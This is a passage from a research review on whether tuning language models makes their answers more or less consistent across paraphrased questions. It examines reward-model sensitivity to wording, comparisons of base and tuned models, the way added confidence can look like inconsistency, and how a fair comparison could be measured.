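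Using a larger general-purpose model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. When Zhou and Li asked Qwen3-235B to rank the four answers, its pairwise accuracy nearly equalled Skywork's, but only 16% of its rankings stayed the same across the wordings. Some of this instability may come from the order of the answers rather than the wording, because the researchers shuffled them before each ranking. When the model instead gave each answer its own score, consistency was 40%.

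A robotics study checked its paraphrases more strictly. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied models that watch a robot's movements and score its progress towards a written goal from 1 to 5. They kept 2,390 recorded movements fixed and varied only the wording of the goal, using 21,673 paraphrases. Three language models checked every paraphrase, and the researchers discarded it if any model marked it as different in meaning. In a sample of 210, this procedure caught 24 of the 25 paraphrases that human annotators had flagged.

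The researchers counted how often the same movement received a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. With GPT-5.1, this happened for 15% of movements when the paraphrases only replaced words with synonyms, and for 30% when they turned a description of an action into a description of the desired result, or the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached 61% with these action-result paraphrases. Each movement had about nine paraphrases, so these percentages can be high even if each paraphrase rarely changes the verdict. For GPT-5.1, about 4% of the synonym paraphrases and 10% of the action-result paraphrases reversed the verdict given under the original wording.

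Some of these reversals could be harmless in training, because a wording that raised every movement's score equally wouldn't change their ranking. But when Jeung and colleagues had the models pick the best of several recorded movements, models with fewer reversals chose better than others with a similar average error. This suggests that rewording affected the rankings too.

### When the same formula predicts more consistency

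A reward that varies with wording doesn't by itself make the trained model less consistent than the starting model, because the starting model may vary too. Subtracting the log-odds formula for one wording from the formula for the other gives

gap after training = gap before training + (change in reward difference between wordings) / β

where the gap is the difference in log-odds of yes between the two wordings. Both terms on the right can be positive or negative. These imaginary cases, all with β = 0.1, show what can happen. Each cell gives the first wording and then the second.

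| Chance of yes before | Reward for yes minus reward for no | Chance of yes after | Effect on the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | +0.15, −0.15 | 82%, 18% | created |
| 60%, 40% | +0.15, +0.15 | 87%, 75% | removed |
| 60%, 40% | −0.04, +0.04 | 50%, 50% | removed |
| 60%, 40% | 0, 0 | 60%, 40% | unchanged |
| 10%, 5% | +0.25, +0.25 | 58%, 39% | created |

The second case is the main counterargument to the argument so far. The starting model answers the two wordings differently, but the reward for yes exceeds the reward for no by the same amount under both. Training makes yes more likely under both wordings until the answers match. If reward models are more consistent across wordings than the models they train, preference tuning should often make answers more consistent in this way.

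A steady reward doesn't by itself make answers more consistent. In the second case, training leaves the gap in log-odds unchanged, and the probabilities end up closer only because both have moved towards 100%, where the same gap in log-odds makes a smaller difference in probability. If the reward is steady but equal for both answers, as in the fourth case, the flip remains. In the fifth case, a steady reward creates a flip by moving two answers that were firmly no into the middle of the range. For tuning to improve consistency in this way, the reward must be higher for the same answer under every wording, and by enough to outweigh the starting model's variation.

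Some reward models may be steady enough. Jeung and colleagues also tested two models trained to score robot movements, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both gave contradictory verdicts on 3% of movements when the goal was reworded with synonyms. With more demanding rewrites, they did so on 9% and 11%, less often than any of the general-purpose models. Training on examples of the task seems to have taught the two models to follow the goal rather than its phrasing. But the test compared them with other scorers, not with models they had trained, so it supports the reply only by analogy.

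Developers can also deliberately train a reward model to score paraphrases more consistently. Wu and colleagues' regularized model lost much less accuracy to paraphrasing than a standard reward model did on ordinary chat and safety questions, though not on reasoning. When they used it to select a chat model's answers or to train on them, a judge model preferred the results to the standard reward model's in up to 59% of comparisons. Their penalty covers only paraphrased answers, because paraphrasing the prompts worked less well in early experiments. It therefore doesn't directly discourage rewards from varying with the wording of the prompt, which is the variation the hypothesis is about.

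Other evidence suggests that reward training can make a model sensitive to wording in ways that the underlying language model was not. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examines how short phrases placed at the start of a text shift a model's preferences. The language models had different patterns of preference before reward training and similar ones afterwards, which suggests that the later patterns came mainly from the training data. An added phrase can carry information that a paraphrase doesn't, so this fault is related to inconsistency across paraphrases but distinct from it.

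Reward models also differ from one another. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared how ten open reward models scored every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and found large differences between models trained for similar purposes. If reward models differ as much in how they respond to rewording, the same tuning method could make one chat model less consistent and another more consistent. That would fit the split between Llama 2 and Yi, on the one hand, and Llama 3, but nobody outside the companies can check this without their reward models.

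To predict the direction for a particular model, we would need to know the starting model's gap between wordings, the change in reward difference on the same questions, and β. Even small variations in reward can matter. If the starting model says yes 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other, a reward difference between yes and no of +0.04 under the first and −0.04 under the second doubles the gap in log-odds at β = 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to judges who prefer yes 51 to 49 under the first wording and no 51 to 49 under the second. Zhou and Li's rankings show that rewards vary with wording, but we can't tell from a ranking whether the variation is larger or smaller than 0.04.

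## Studies that find tuned models more consistent

Under the formulas in the previous section, preference tuning can make answers more consistent if training favours the same answer under every wording. This is most likely when a question has a correct answer. The main studies that find tuned models more consistent than base models used such questions. Moore and colleagues found lower consistency on contested questions.

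### One base model and ten tuned versions

Fierro and colleagues compared LLaMA-7b, a base model from Meta, with ten versions that another research group had instruction-tuned. That group trained all ten the same way, but each on a different data set. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote one of the data sets, and another consists of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Differences among the ten models should therefore come mainly from the data.

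The researchers ran three tests:

- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as mathematics, history and law. The researchers left the questions alone and varied the instruction before them, using three wordings. The score is the spread, which is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across the three.
- PARAREL contains unfinished factual statements in several wordings, such as "X was born in" and "X is originally from". The score is how often the model's most likely completion stays the same.
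- BECEL contains classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The score is how often the label stays the same after a paraphrase. A second score covers negated sentences, where the label should change.

| | Base model | Lowest tuned model | Highest tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, spread in points (lower is more consistent) | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| PARAREL, same completion | 81.9% | 80.5% | 84.8% |
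| BECEL, same label after a paraphrase | 84.7% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| BECEL, different label after a negation | 42.3% | 42.8% | 51.9% |

PARAREL is the most direct test of the hypothesis because it rewords the question itself and counts how often the answer changes. Its results are also the most mixed. The base model's score varied by about 1.4 points depending on the surrounding prompt, so the researchers disregard smaller differences. By that standard, six of the ten tuned models were more consistent than the base model and the other four were about the same.

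On MMLU, all ten tuned models had a smaller spread than the base model, but this measure can miss answer flips. A model that gets only the first 40 of 100 questions right under one instruction and only the last 40 right under another has a spread of zero, although at least 80 of its answers have changed. The tuned models were also more accurate, scoring 34% to 45%, compared with 31% for the base model and 25% for guessing. The tuned model with the smallest gain in accuracy also had the largest spread of the ten, so the steadier scores may partly reflect better knowledge of the material or of the multiple-choice format.

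The researchers trained every model, including the base model, further on each task before measuring the BECEL scores. The averages also combine opposite results from different tasks. Nine of the ten tuned models were more consistent across paraphrases than the base model when judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but nine were less consistent when judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

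All ten tuned models detected negation at least slightly more often than the base model did. Their gains on paraphrases therefore didn't come from a general tendency to ignore changes in the text, including changes that ought to alter their answers.

### A possible cause in how models recall facts

To explain the PARAREL results, Fierro and colleagues used an earlier account of how language models recall facts. In that account, a model given the unfinished sentence "Marie Curie was born in" first adds related information, such as "Warsaw", "physics" and "Polish", to its internal representation of the name. It also passes information about the relation, here a place of birth, to the end of the sentence. Attention layers, which move information between words, then extract the attribute that fits the relation.

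The researchers examined each step:

1. For the subject, they took the model's internal state at the end of the name and found the 50 tokens most strongly associated with it. They then counted how many of these appear in Wikipedia passages that mention the subject. The base model had a lower share than every tuned model.
2. For the relation, they compared the internal representations of paraphrases with those of unrelated sentences. They found no evidence that tuning had improved this step.
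3. For extraction, they counted how often an attention layer's output already pointed to the model's final answer. The base model had one of the highest rates. Among the tuned models, a higher rate went with higher consistency, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.92 in several layers.

They conclude that instruction tuning improves recall of a subject's attributes, and that better recall makes answers more consistent unless tuning also weakens extraction. If "Warsaw" is prominent in the model's representation of Marie Curie, the model can retrieve it from either wording of the question. In the four tuned models that didn't clearly improve, weaker extraction may have cancelled the benefit.

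This account fits the results, but the evidence for it is correlational. The extraction result compares only ten models, and the researchers didn't strengthen or weaken either step to see whether consistency changed. The account also covers only factual questions. A model may associate many words with euthanasia, but none of them is the answer to whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, so better recall wouldn't necessarily make its answers to that question more consistent.

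### How far the improvement extends

Fierro and colleagues repeated the tests on two other pairs of models. FlanT5-XL was more consistent than its base model, with a PARAREL score of 80.1% against 75.5%. Falcon-Instruct was less consistent than its base model, at 72.2% against 76.2%, and its accuracy on the same test was also lower, at 55.0% against 63.5%. The researchers suggest that their prompts may not have suited Falcon.

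The same concern applies to the main comparison, because the base and tuned models received different prompts. On PARAREL, the tuned models received instructions such as "Complete the sentence with as few words as possible." The base model received the unfinished sentence alone or after an opening such as "Everyone knows that". An instruction to be brief may make answers more consistent by narrowing the range of likely ones. Moore and colleagues' study may have the opposite bias, since only the base models received a worked example. The prompts could therefore explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

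All ten tuned versions of LLaMA had instruction tuning but no preference tuning. Their results are evidence against Prediction 1, which says that tuned models are less consistent than their base models, but preference tuning might still reverse the gain in consistency.

Three of the data sets contain answers from OpenAI's preference-tuned chat models, and the models trained on these sets all improved clearly on PARAREL. Imitating a preference-tuned model's answers evidently didn't prevent the improvement, but imitation differs from training on a reward, so this result can't settle what preference tuning does.

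In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, including models trained with human feedback, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transforming information. Larger and more heavily tuned models were more stable across natural phrasings of the same question, although pockets of variability remained at every level of difficulty. This is better evidence about finished chat models than the LLaMA-7b comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the study treats instruction tuning and human feedback together. The study also covers only tasks that have correct answers.

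### Variation that remains after tuning

A tuned model can be more consistent than its base model and still vary a lot. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) had eight small instruction-tuned models sort 4,000 short news items into four categories and answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. They used four wordings of the same instruction and ran each three times to separate the effect of wording from sampling variation.

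The choice of category was mostly stable. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, for example, often gave the same category under two wordings in more than 90% of cases. The format was much less stable in some models, as these shares of answers with readable JSON show:

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
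| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Hermes 3 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

Some of the failures may come from the limit of 150 tokens per answer. Most answers included text outside the JSON, and a long introduction could have used up the limit before the JSON was complete. Even so, a program that relied on Llama 3 would have worked with one wording and usually failed with another. Tuning does not inevitably cause such large swings in format, since Hermes 3, which a different developer built on the closely related Llama 3.1, was steady under all four wordings.

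Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 tuned models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They reworded MMLU questions by either replacing words with synonyms or rearranging the sentences while keeping the words. They turned off random sampling, so changes in the answers should reflect the rewording.

Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.64. The larger figure probably overstates sensitivity to wording, because the synonyms also replaced technical terms in the answer options. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities" and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". Someone who had learned the standard terms could find the new question harder. The rearranged version keeps these terms, so it's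 a better test of paraphrase consistency, but its small drop in accuracy is only a lower bound on the share of answers that changed.

Larger models were not reliably steadier in this study. GPT-OSS-120b, one of the most accurate, lost 9.7 points of accuracy on questions reworded with synonyms, while Llama 3.2 1B lost only 0.9. But the small model scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would give. It had little accuracy to lose, so its small drop doesn't show that it answered consistently.

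On another test, the models wrote free-text answers about clinical cases, and an automatic judge scored the answers out of 50. Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by at most 2.5 points in all but the smallest model. Here too, the answers could have changed without changing the score, because two answers can earn the same total by meeting different criteria.

In some tasks, wording has little effect on most models. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) compared six prompts for finding statements that a source text doesn't support. Performance was generally stable across the prompts, but Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct's varied significantly. It did best with a prompt that avoided the word "hallucination" and asked what the source "supports" rather than what "contradicts" it.

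Tests that look for the worst wording produce much larger figures. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompts, 45.48 points below its score with the best. According to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), the benchmark measures sensitivity separately for each request, and the worst prompts are often hard to predict.

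The gap between the best and worst wordings of a request can be far larger than the difference a user would normally see. If a model had an independent 50% chance of success on each of ten wordings, the best of the ten would succeed 99.9% of the time and the worst 0.1%, even though no wording is better than any other. Best and worst scores are useful to someone who needs a system never to fail, but they don't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase changes the answer.

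### Questions with and without correct answers

Higher accuracy alone can make a model more consistent across wordings. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly under each of two wordings, it must give the same answer under both at least 90% of the time, because it gets only 5% wrong under each. Below 50% accuracy, accuracy does not guarantee any agreement.

A simple model shows how agreement rises with accuracy. Suppose a question has four options, the model picks the correct one with probability *a* under each wording, and its errors fall evenly and independently on the other three. Two wordings then receive the same answer with probability

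*a*² + (1 − *a*)²/3

The first term is the chance that both answers are correct, and the second is the chance that both are wrong in the same way.

| Accuracy under each wording | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0% | 25% |
| 45% | 0% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 65% |
| 95% | 90% | 90% |

The first two rows use the MMLU accuracy of LLaMA-7b and of its most accurate tuned version. On these assumptions, the improvement between them adds only about five points of agreement, while an improvement from 80% to 95% adds about 25. Real errors aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a subject tends to make the same mistake under both wordings. So actual agreement can be much higher than the figures in the last column.

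Greater accuracy can't explain all of the improvement in consistency. On PARAREL, one of the tuned models was more consistent than the base model (83.8% against 81.9%) but slightly less accurate (71.6% against 71.8%). It may have repeated the same wrong answers more often, or it may have got the same facts right under more of the wordings.

A contested question has no correct answer for training to move a model towards. Training may favour yes in one example and no in another, or favour a balanced answer that fits neither option. This could explain why tuning makes models more consistent on factual questions but less consistent on contested ones, such as whether euthanasia is acceptable.

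Studies of tuned models also find that wording matters when a task requires judgement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to models that evaluate other models' answers. Human annotators rated the wordings as highly equivalent, averaging 76 out of 100, but the models' judgements agreed poorly from one wording to another. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose the most important genes from a set of borderline candidates. Repeating either of two similar prompts could produce nearly the same selection every time, but the two prompts produced different selections. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference in selections may have been appropriate.

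Language models can change their answers to opinion questions even when a change to the question leaves its meaning intact. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reviews survey research in which typing errors and similar changes significantly shifted models' answers, although people's answers are known to withstand them. These studies lack the base models needed to show that tuning caused the variation, but they make it plausible that wording matters more on contested questions.

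The comparisons between base and tuned models don't divide neatly by subject, however:

| Models compared | Questions | Paraphrase consistency after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7b and ten tuned versions | factual | higher in six, about the same in four |
| T5-XL and FlanT5-XL | factual | higher |
| Falcon-7b and Falcon-Instruct | factual | lower |
| Llama 2 and Yi, base and chat | contested | lower |
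| Llama 3, base and chat | contested | probably higher |

The type of question could explain part of the disagreement between the studies, but not all of it. Falcon became less consistent on facts, and Llama 3 probably became more consistent on contested questions. The multiple-choice tests described in the first section also show that a correct answer isn't necessarily stable.

It's also hard to tell how large that part is, because the studies differ in other ways that could contribute to their opposite results. Fierro and colleagues tested small instruction-tuned models and, on PARAREL, counted changes in the most likely answer. Moore and colleagues tested larger chat models and compared the probabilities given to all the options. To isolate the effect of subject matter, researchers would need to give factual and contested questions to the same base and tuned models and score both sets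 the same way.

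## Whether the measures mistake confidence for inconsistency

The choice of score could explain some of this disagreement. On the scale that Moore and colleagues use, a model that assigned 50% each to yes and no under every wording of every question would get zero, the score for perfect consistency, even though its sampled answers would be random.

A third view of the evidence is that tuning makes models more confident, and that the score counts part of the added confidence as inconsistency.

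### How confidence changes the score

Suppose a base model gives yes a probability of 55% under one wording of the euthanasia question and 45% under the other, while its tuned version gives 95% and 5%. Both models' more likely answer changes from yes to no, so they are equally inconsistent by a count of flips. On Moore and colleagues' scale, which has a maximum of about .46, the base model scores .04 and the tuned model .38.

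Yet the tuned model may distinguish between the wordings exactly as the base model does. The base model's log-odds of yes are +0.20 and −0.20, and multiplying them by about 14.7 gives the tuned model's, +2.94 and −2.94. This is sharpening, which moves probability towards the answer that was already most likely for each wording. It doesn't require training. Sampling temperature divides the log-odds, so running the base model at a temperature of 0.07 instead of 1 would have the same effect. As *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out, temperature can only flatten or sharpen preferences that a model already has.

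Sharpening can also lower the score. Suppose the same base model gives yes 60% and 80% under two wordings of a question about women's rights. Multiplying these log-odds by 14.7 brings both probabilities close to 100%, and the score falls from .08 to .02. Smaller multipliers have a different effect:

| Log-odds multiplied by | Euthanasia, chance of yes | Score | Women's rights, chance of yes | Score |
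|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 55%, 45% | .04 | 60%, 80% | .08 |
| 2 | 60%, 40% | .07 | 69%, 94% | .12 |
| 5 | 73%, 27% | .17 | 88%, 99.9% | .11 |
| 14.7 | 95%, 5% | .38 | 99.7%, almost 100% | .02 |

Mild sharpening raises both scores, but strong sharpening makes them diverge, because each score then depends almost entirely on whether the base model's answers fell on both sides of 50% or only one.

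Moore and colleagues' topic results fit this pattern. Llama 3's base model never scored above .20 for inconsistency, while its chat version's scores spanned almost the whole scale. The base model could have switched between favoring yes and favoring no on every topic and still scored that low, because alternating between 77% and 23% yes gives a score of only .20. Paraphrase scores also varied more from topic to topic in the tuned models than in the base models.

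Sharpening could explain why Llama 3's chat version was less consistent than its base model across questions on the same topic but probably more consistent across paraphrases. Different questions on a topic will often fall on opposite sides of 50%, while paraphrases of one question will usually fall on the same side. Paraphrase consistency fell in Llama 2 and Yi. For sharpening to explain that too, it would have to be milder, as in the second row of the table, or the base models would have to flip more often.

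The sharpening explanation is hard to refute because it can account for both a rise and a fall in the scores, and the amount of sharpening can't be worked out from the published averages. For now it is an inference from the pattern of scores, but researchers could test it with the raw probabilities. If tuning only sharpened the answers, multiplying the base model's log-odds by a single number would give the tuned model's log-odds for every wording, and both models would change their answers on exactly the same questions. Others could run this test because Moore and colleagues have released their questions and code. They also calculated a score from the final answers alone, which sharpening can't change, but they discuss it only when comparing models with people.

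The score uses probabilities because final answers alone can't distinguish a model that is undecided on every question from one that is certain of opposite answers when a question is reworded. It is designed to rate confident reversals as worse. This is a problem only when someone takes a higher score as evidence that a model has become more sensitive to wording.

### Whether base models are that hesitant

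The argument holds only if base models are uncertain about their answers and tuned models are not. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) provide evidence on both points in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models, including base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, 25 questions from a US census survey and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option letter.

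The base models' answers hardly depended on the question. Americans divide almost evenly when asked their sex, and nearly all answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Each base model spread its probability about equally widely on both questions. Larger base models spread their probability more evenly than smaller ones. When the researchers averaged over orders of the options, to cancel preferences for a letter such as A, the base models' answers came close to an even split. The tuned models' answers were much more concentrated on some questions than on others, as sharpening would produce.

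A base model of this kind would look consistent on Moore and colleagues' scale because the question barely affects its answers. But an even split after averaging across option orders can also come from a model that confidently picks A every time. Moore and colleagues shuffled the options too, so a strong preference for one letter would have raised their inconsistency scores, and they report no such preference in most of their large models. Low confidence is therefore the likelier reason for the base models' low inconsistency scores.

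Other studies find that tuning increases models' confidence beyond what their accuracy justifies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but it also raised calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 13.1%.

Even a multiplier of 14.7 is possible. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) had to divide the log-odds of one model's stated confidence by about 47.9 to make it fit the model's accuracy on medical questions. However, that model wrote its confidence as a number, and the paper compared it with the model's accuracy, not with a base model. The result therefore shows that overconfidence can be this large, but not how much tuning contributes to it.

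Tuned models also differ in how concentrated their answers are. *SocioBench* (2025) compared four models' answers to ten survey questions with people's answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's answers were the most concentrated, while Qwen3-32B tended to spread its answers more evenly.

### The same problem in the variance measure

Cox and colleagues' comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 is the other main evidence that tuning lowers paraphrase consistency. Sharpening also affects their measure, which is the share of total variance that comes from wording. Sharpening the base model raises this share from 1% to 81% for the imaginary euthanasia question and lowers it from 5% to about 0.1% for the women's rights question.

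The observed differences are much smaller. With two wordings and six answers to each, wording accounted for 34.0% of the variance in the base model and 38.0% in the chat model on one set of factual questions. On another set, the figures were 25.5% and 32.1%. A model that ignored wording would score about 16.7%. Modest sharpening could produce gaps of this size between the base and chat models.

Cox and colleagues also measured how well the variation among 12 answers predicted whether the model was wrong, using a score on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They took either all 12 answers from one wording or two from each of six wordings. On the first set of questions, using six wordings instead of one raised the chat model's score from 79.2 to 83.6, but the base model's only from 87.5 to 88.1.

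They attribute this to overfitting, but sharpening would have a similar effect. A sharpened model gives nearly the same answer each time someone repeats a question, even when it is uncertain, but rewording the question can change the answer and reveal that uncertainty. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### A measure that gives no credit for constant answers

In a preliminary experiment, Caspar Oesterheld used a measure that takes a model's overall range of answers into account. He wanted to know whether consistency could serve as a training signal in philosophy, where people often disagree about the right answer but can agree that two wordings deserve the same one. He had language models slightly reword critiques from a data set called LMCA, and he approved 398 of the reworded versions by hand. Each model he tested then scored each version 20 to 40 times on a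 scale from 0 to 1.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the average score for each of the two versions and square the difference.
2. Subtract (Var(X) + Var(Y))/*n*, where the variances are those of the scores for each version and *n* is the number of scores. This removes the difference that chance alone would produce.
3. Average the results over the rewrites and divide by the variance of the model's scores across the whole data set.

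The subtraction matters even with 20 scores per version. If both versions have a true average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, the squared difference between the sample averages will be 0.004 on average, although the true difference is zero. The corrected estimate averages zero, so individual estimates can be negative.

Dividing the squared differences by the variance keeps a hesitant model from looking more consistent just because its scores span a narrower range. If one model gave the same scores as another but squeezed them into a tenth of the range, its squared differences and its variance would both be 100 times smaller, so the ratio would be the same.

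Oesterheld compared this measure with each model's error rate in ranking the critiques. A positive correlation means that models that rank more accurately are also more consistent.

| Comparison | Number | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, one outlier removed | 32 | 0.38 (*p* = 0.030) | 0.36 (*p* = 0.042) |
| Different models, outlier included | 33 | 0.19 (*p* = 0.30) | 0.35 (*p* = 0.046) |
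| GPT-5 Nano, different prompts and temperatures | 116 | 0.24 (*p* = 0.0095) | 0.28 (*p* = 0.0024) |
| Claude Haiku 3, different prompts and temperatures | 105 | 0.03 (*p* = 0.78) | 0.13 (*p* = 0.19) |

The outlier, a version of Qwen3, was about ten times as inconsistent as the next most inconsistent model. Oesterheld concludes that better models tend to be more consistent but the relation isn't strong, and notes that the small GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models. He regards the GPT-5 Nano result as fairly strong evidence of a weak correlation. The confidence intervals for individual prompts were so wide that nearly all overlapped. The Haiku data are incomplete because Anthropic retired the model.

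He also admits that dividing by overall variance has a weakness. A model can increase its variance by giving many scores of 0 and 1, which may make it easier to treat two versions alike. Oesterheld's score can therefore favour a decisive model, whereas Moore and colleagues' score can favour a hesitant one. The experiment compared finished models and prompts, so it doesn't test whether tuning lowers consistency.

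### Letters that disagree with the written answer

The probabilities of the option letters may not reflect the answer a model would write. A chat model might begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, and then the letters' probabilities at the first position poorly predict what follows.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six tuned models on 414 opinion questions. They compared the most probable option letter at the start of each answer with the option that the full answer chose, which they identified using a classifier. In the chat versions of Llama 2, the two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals accounted for many, but not all, of the mismatches.

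When the researchers shuffled the options, the written answers changed less than the letters in five of the six models. Some of this consistency may come from refusals, because a model that always declines to answer is perfectly consistent. The smallest Llama 2 model declined to answer about half the questions.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, found a similar difference when ten tuned models predicted how people would answer political surveys. The researchers reversed the order of the options and switched between letters and full text, then measured how well the answers agreed on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

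| Size of model (billions of parameters) | First-token probability | Model may write only a valid option | Free answer, classified afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | .34 | .18 | .20 |
| 7–8 | .23 | .49 | .54 |
| 32–70 | .27 | .74 | .76 |

For all but the smallest models, answers looked much less stable when measured by letter probabilities than by the other methods. Both studies changed the format or order of the options but not the questions, so the effect on paraphrases could be smaller.

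The objection applies only weakly to the study by Moore and colleagues, who knew of Wang and colleagues' results and checked for this problem. They asked the models to write a paragraph of arguments about each question and had Llama 3 judge which answer each paragraph supported. Most models were somewhat less consistent in these paragraphs than in their multiple-choice answers. On topic consistency, only Llama 2 did better in the paragraphs. The inconsistency should have shrunk in the paragraphs if the multiple-choice letters had caused most of it.

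Reading the written answers would also make it harder to compare chat models with base models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers rank the probabilities of the options because base models follow instructions too poorly for their free text to be interpretable. Using the best method for each model would therefore mean measuring the two kinds differently. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), which also studies models without instruction training, scores the full text of each option, adjusted for length, for every model it compares. This method would measure base and chat models the same way and keep models' preferences for particular option letters from affecting the results.

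### Prompts that suit one model better

A prompt can also affect the two models differently. Moore and colleagues gave a worked example only to the base models, and there is evidence that such examples can have a large influence. When Wang and colleagues showed the largest Llama 2 chat model a template ending in "Answer: C", C was the most likely letter about 85% of the time. With an instruction to start the answer with a letter, the figure was 32%.

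It's hard to say whether the example made the base models look more or less consistent. A model that copied the word "yes" from the example would look more consistent. But Moore and colleagues shuffled the order of the example's options, so a model that copied the letter would look less consistent.

Chat models use a template of markers to show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, adding this template to an instruction-tuned model raised its calibration error by another 2.74%. If part of that increase is added confidence, the template could change the model's consistency score without further training.

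### Scoring that rejects correct answers

Automatic scoring can make differences in phrasing look like differences in accuracy. *Flaw or Artifact?* tested seven tuned models on six sets of questions, with 12 versions of the instructions and answer format for each set. It compared scoring based on option probabilities or rigid answer-extraction rules with using a separate language model to check whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

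On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions under the first method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The study reports a range of 17 points here, which is impossible for 12 values with that standard deviation. The intended figure may be 1.7.) The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between versions rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

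Automatic rules don't always cause this problem. On mathematics questions, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the language model's.

Human annotation gives a better idea of how much sensitivity is left. Annotators judged one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six sets, under all 12 versions of the prompt. Across the sets, the model answered 73% of the questions either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. For the other 27%, the answer was correct under some versions and wrong under others, which a steady average accuracy can hide. The share of questions that were always right or always wrong ranged from 88% for short factual questions to 52% for difficult science questions.

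So better scoring reduces the measured sensitivity but doesn't eliminate it. The study includes no base models, so it can't show whether poor scoring affects tuned models more. That is plausible for free-text answers, which a chat model may phrase in many ways. Poor scoring matters less for Moore and colleagues' test, where no synonyms could be mistaken for a different answer.

### Why a confident reversal still matters

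Sharpening changes what users see, though it may add nothing to the way a model distinguishes between wordings. Suppose two people ask the imaginary base model about euthanasia and each receives one sampled answer. Their answers differ 49.5% of the time if they use the same wording and 50.5% if they use different wordings, so the wording makes almost no practical difference. In the sharpened model, those figures are 9.5% and 90.5%.

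A user would also find the problem harder to notice in the sharpened model. Someone who asks the base model the same question several times will soon see that it has no settled answer. The sharpened model will usually repeat its answer, so the user would have to reword the question to see it change. If the software always selects the most likely answer, the two models behave identically, and both reverse their answers every time the question is reworded.

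In theory, sharpening may also depend on a question's wording. Under the RLHF formula with β at 0.1, for the probability of yes to rise from 55% to 95% under one wording and fall from 45% to 5% under another, yes would have to score about 0.27 higher than no under the first wording and 0.27 lower under the second. In a real network, though, training on other questions might make a model more decisive in general, which could sharpen its answers to the euthanasia question without any such difference in reward.

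### What a fair comparison would report

A fair test would give the base and tuned models the same wordings, read their answers in the same way, and repeat the comparison with and without worked examples and chat templates. It would need many wordings as well. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses 30 paraphrases of each question and combines them with four instructions and five sampling settings, which makes 600 combinations per question. *PARC* (2025), a framework for models that process images and text, reports accuracy, certainty and consistency as separate scores. A comparison of base and tuned language models could do the same, with more than one measure of consistency:

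| Measure | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with an answer flip | Sharpening alone can't change it | Counts a move from 51% to 49% as a full reversal |
| Distance between the probabilities | Shows how large the change is | Favours hesitant models |
| Average probability of the most likely answer | Shows how confident the model is under a single wording | Says nothing about the effect of wording |
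| Difference between wordings, relative to the variance across questions | Gives no credit for constant answers | Can favour models that give extreme answers |
| Agreement between written answers | Reflects what users read | Hard to apply to base models |
| Accuracy, where a correct answer exists | Separates steady knowledge from steady error | Unavailable for contested questions |

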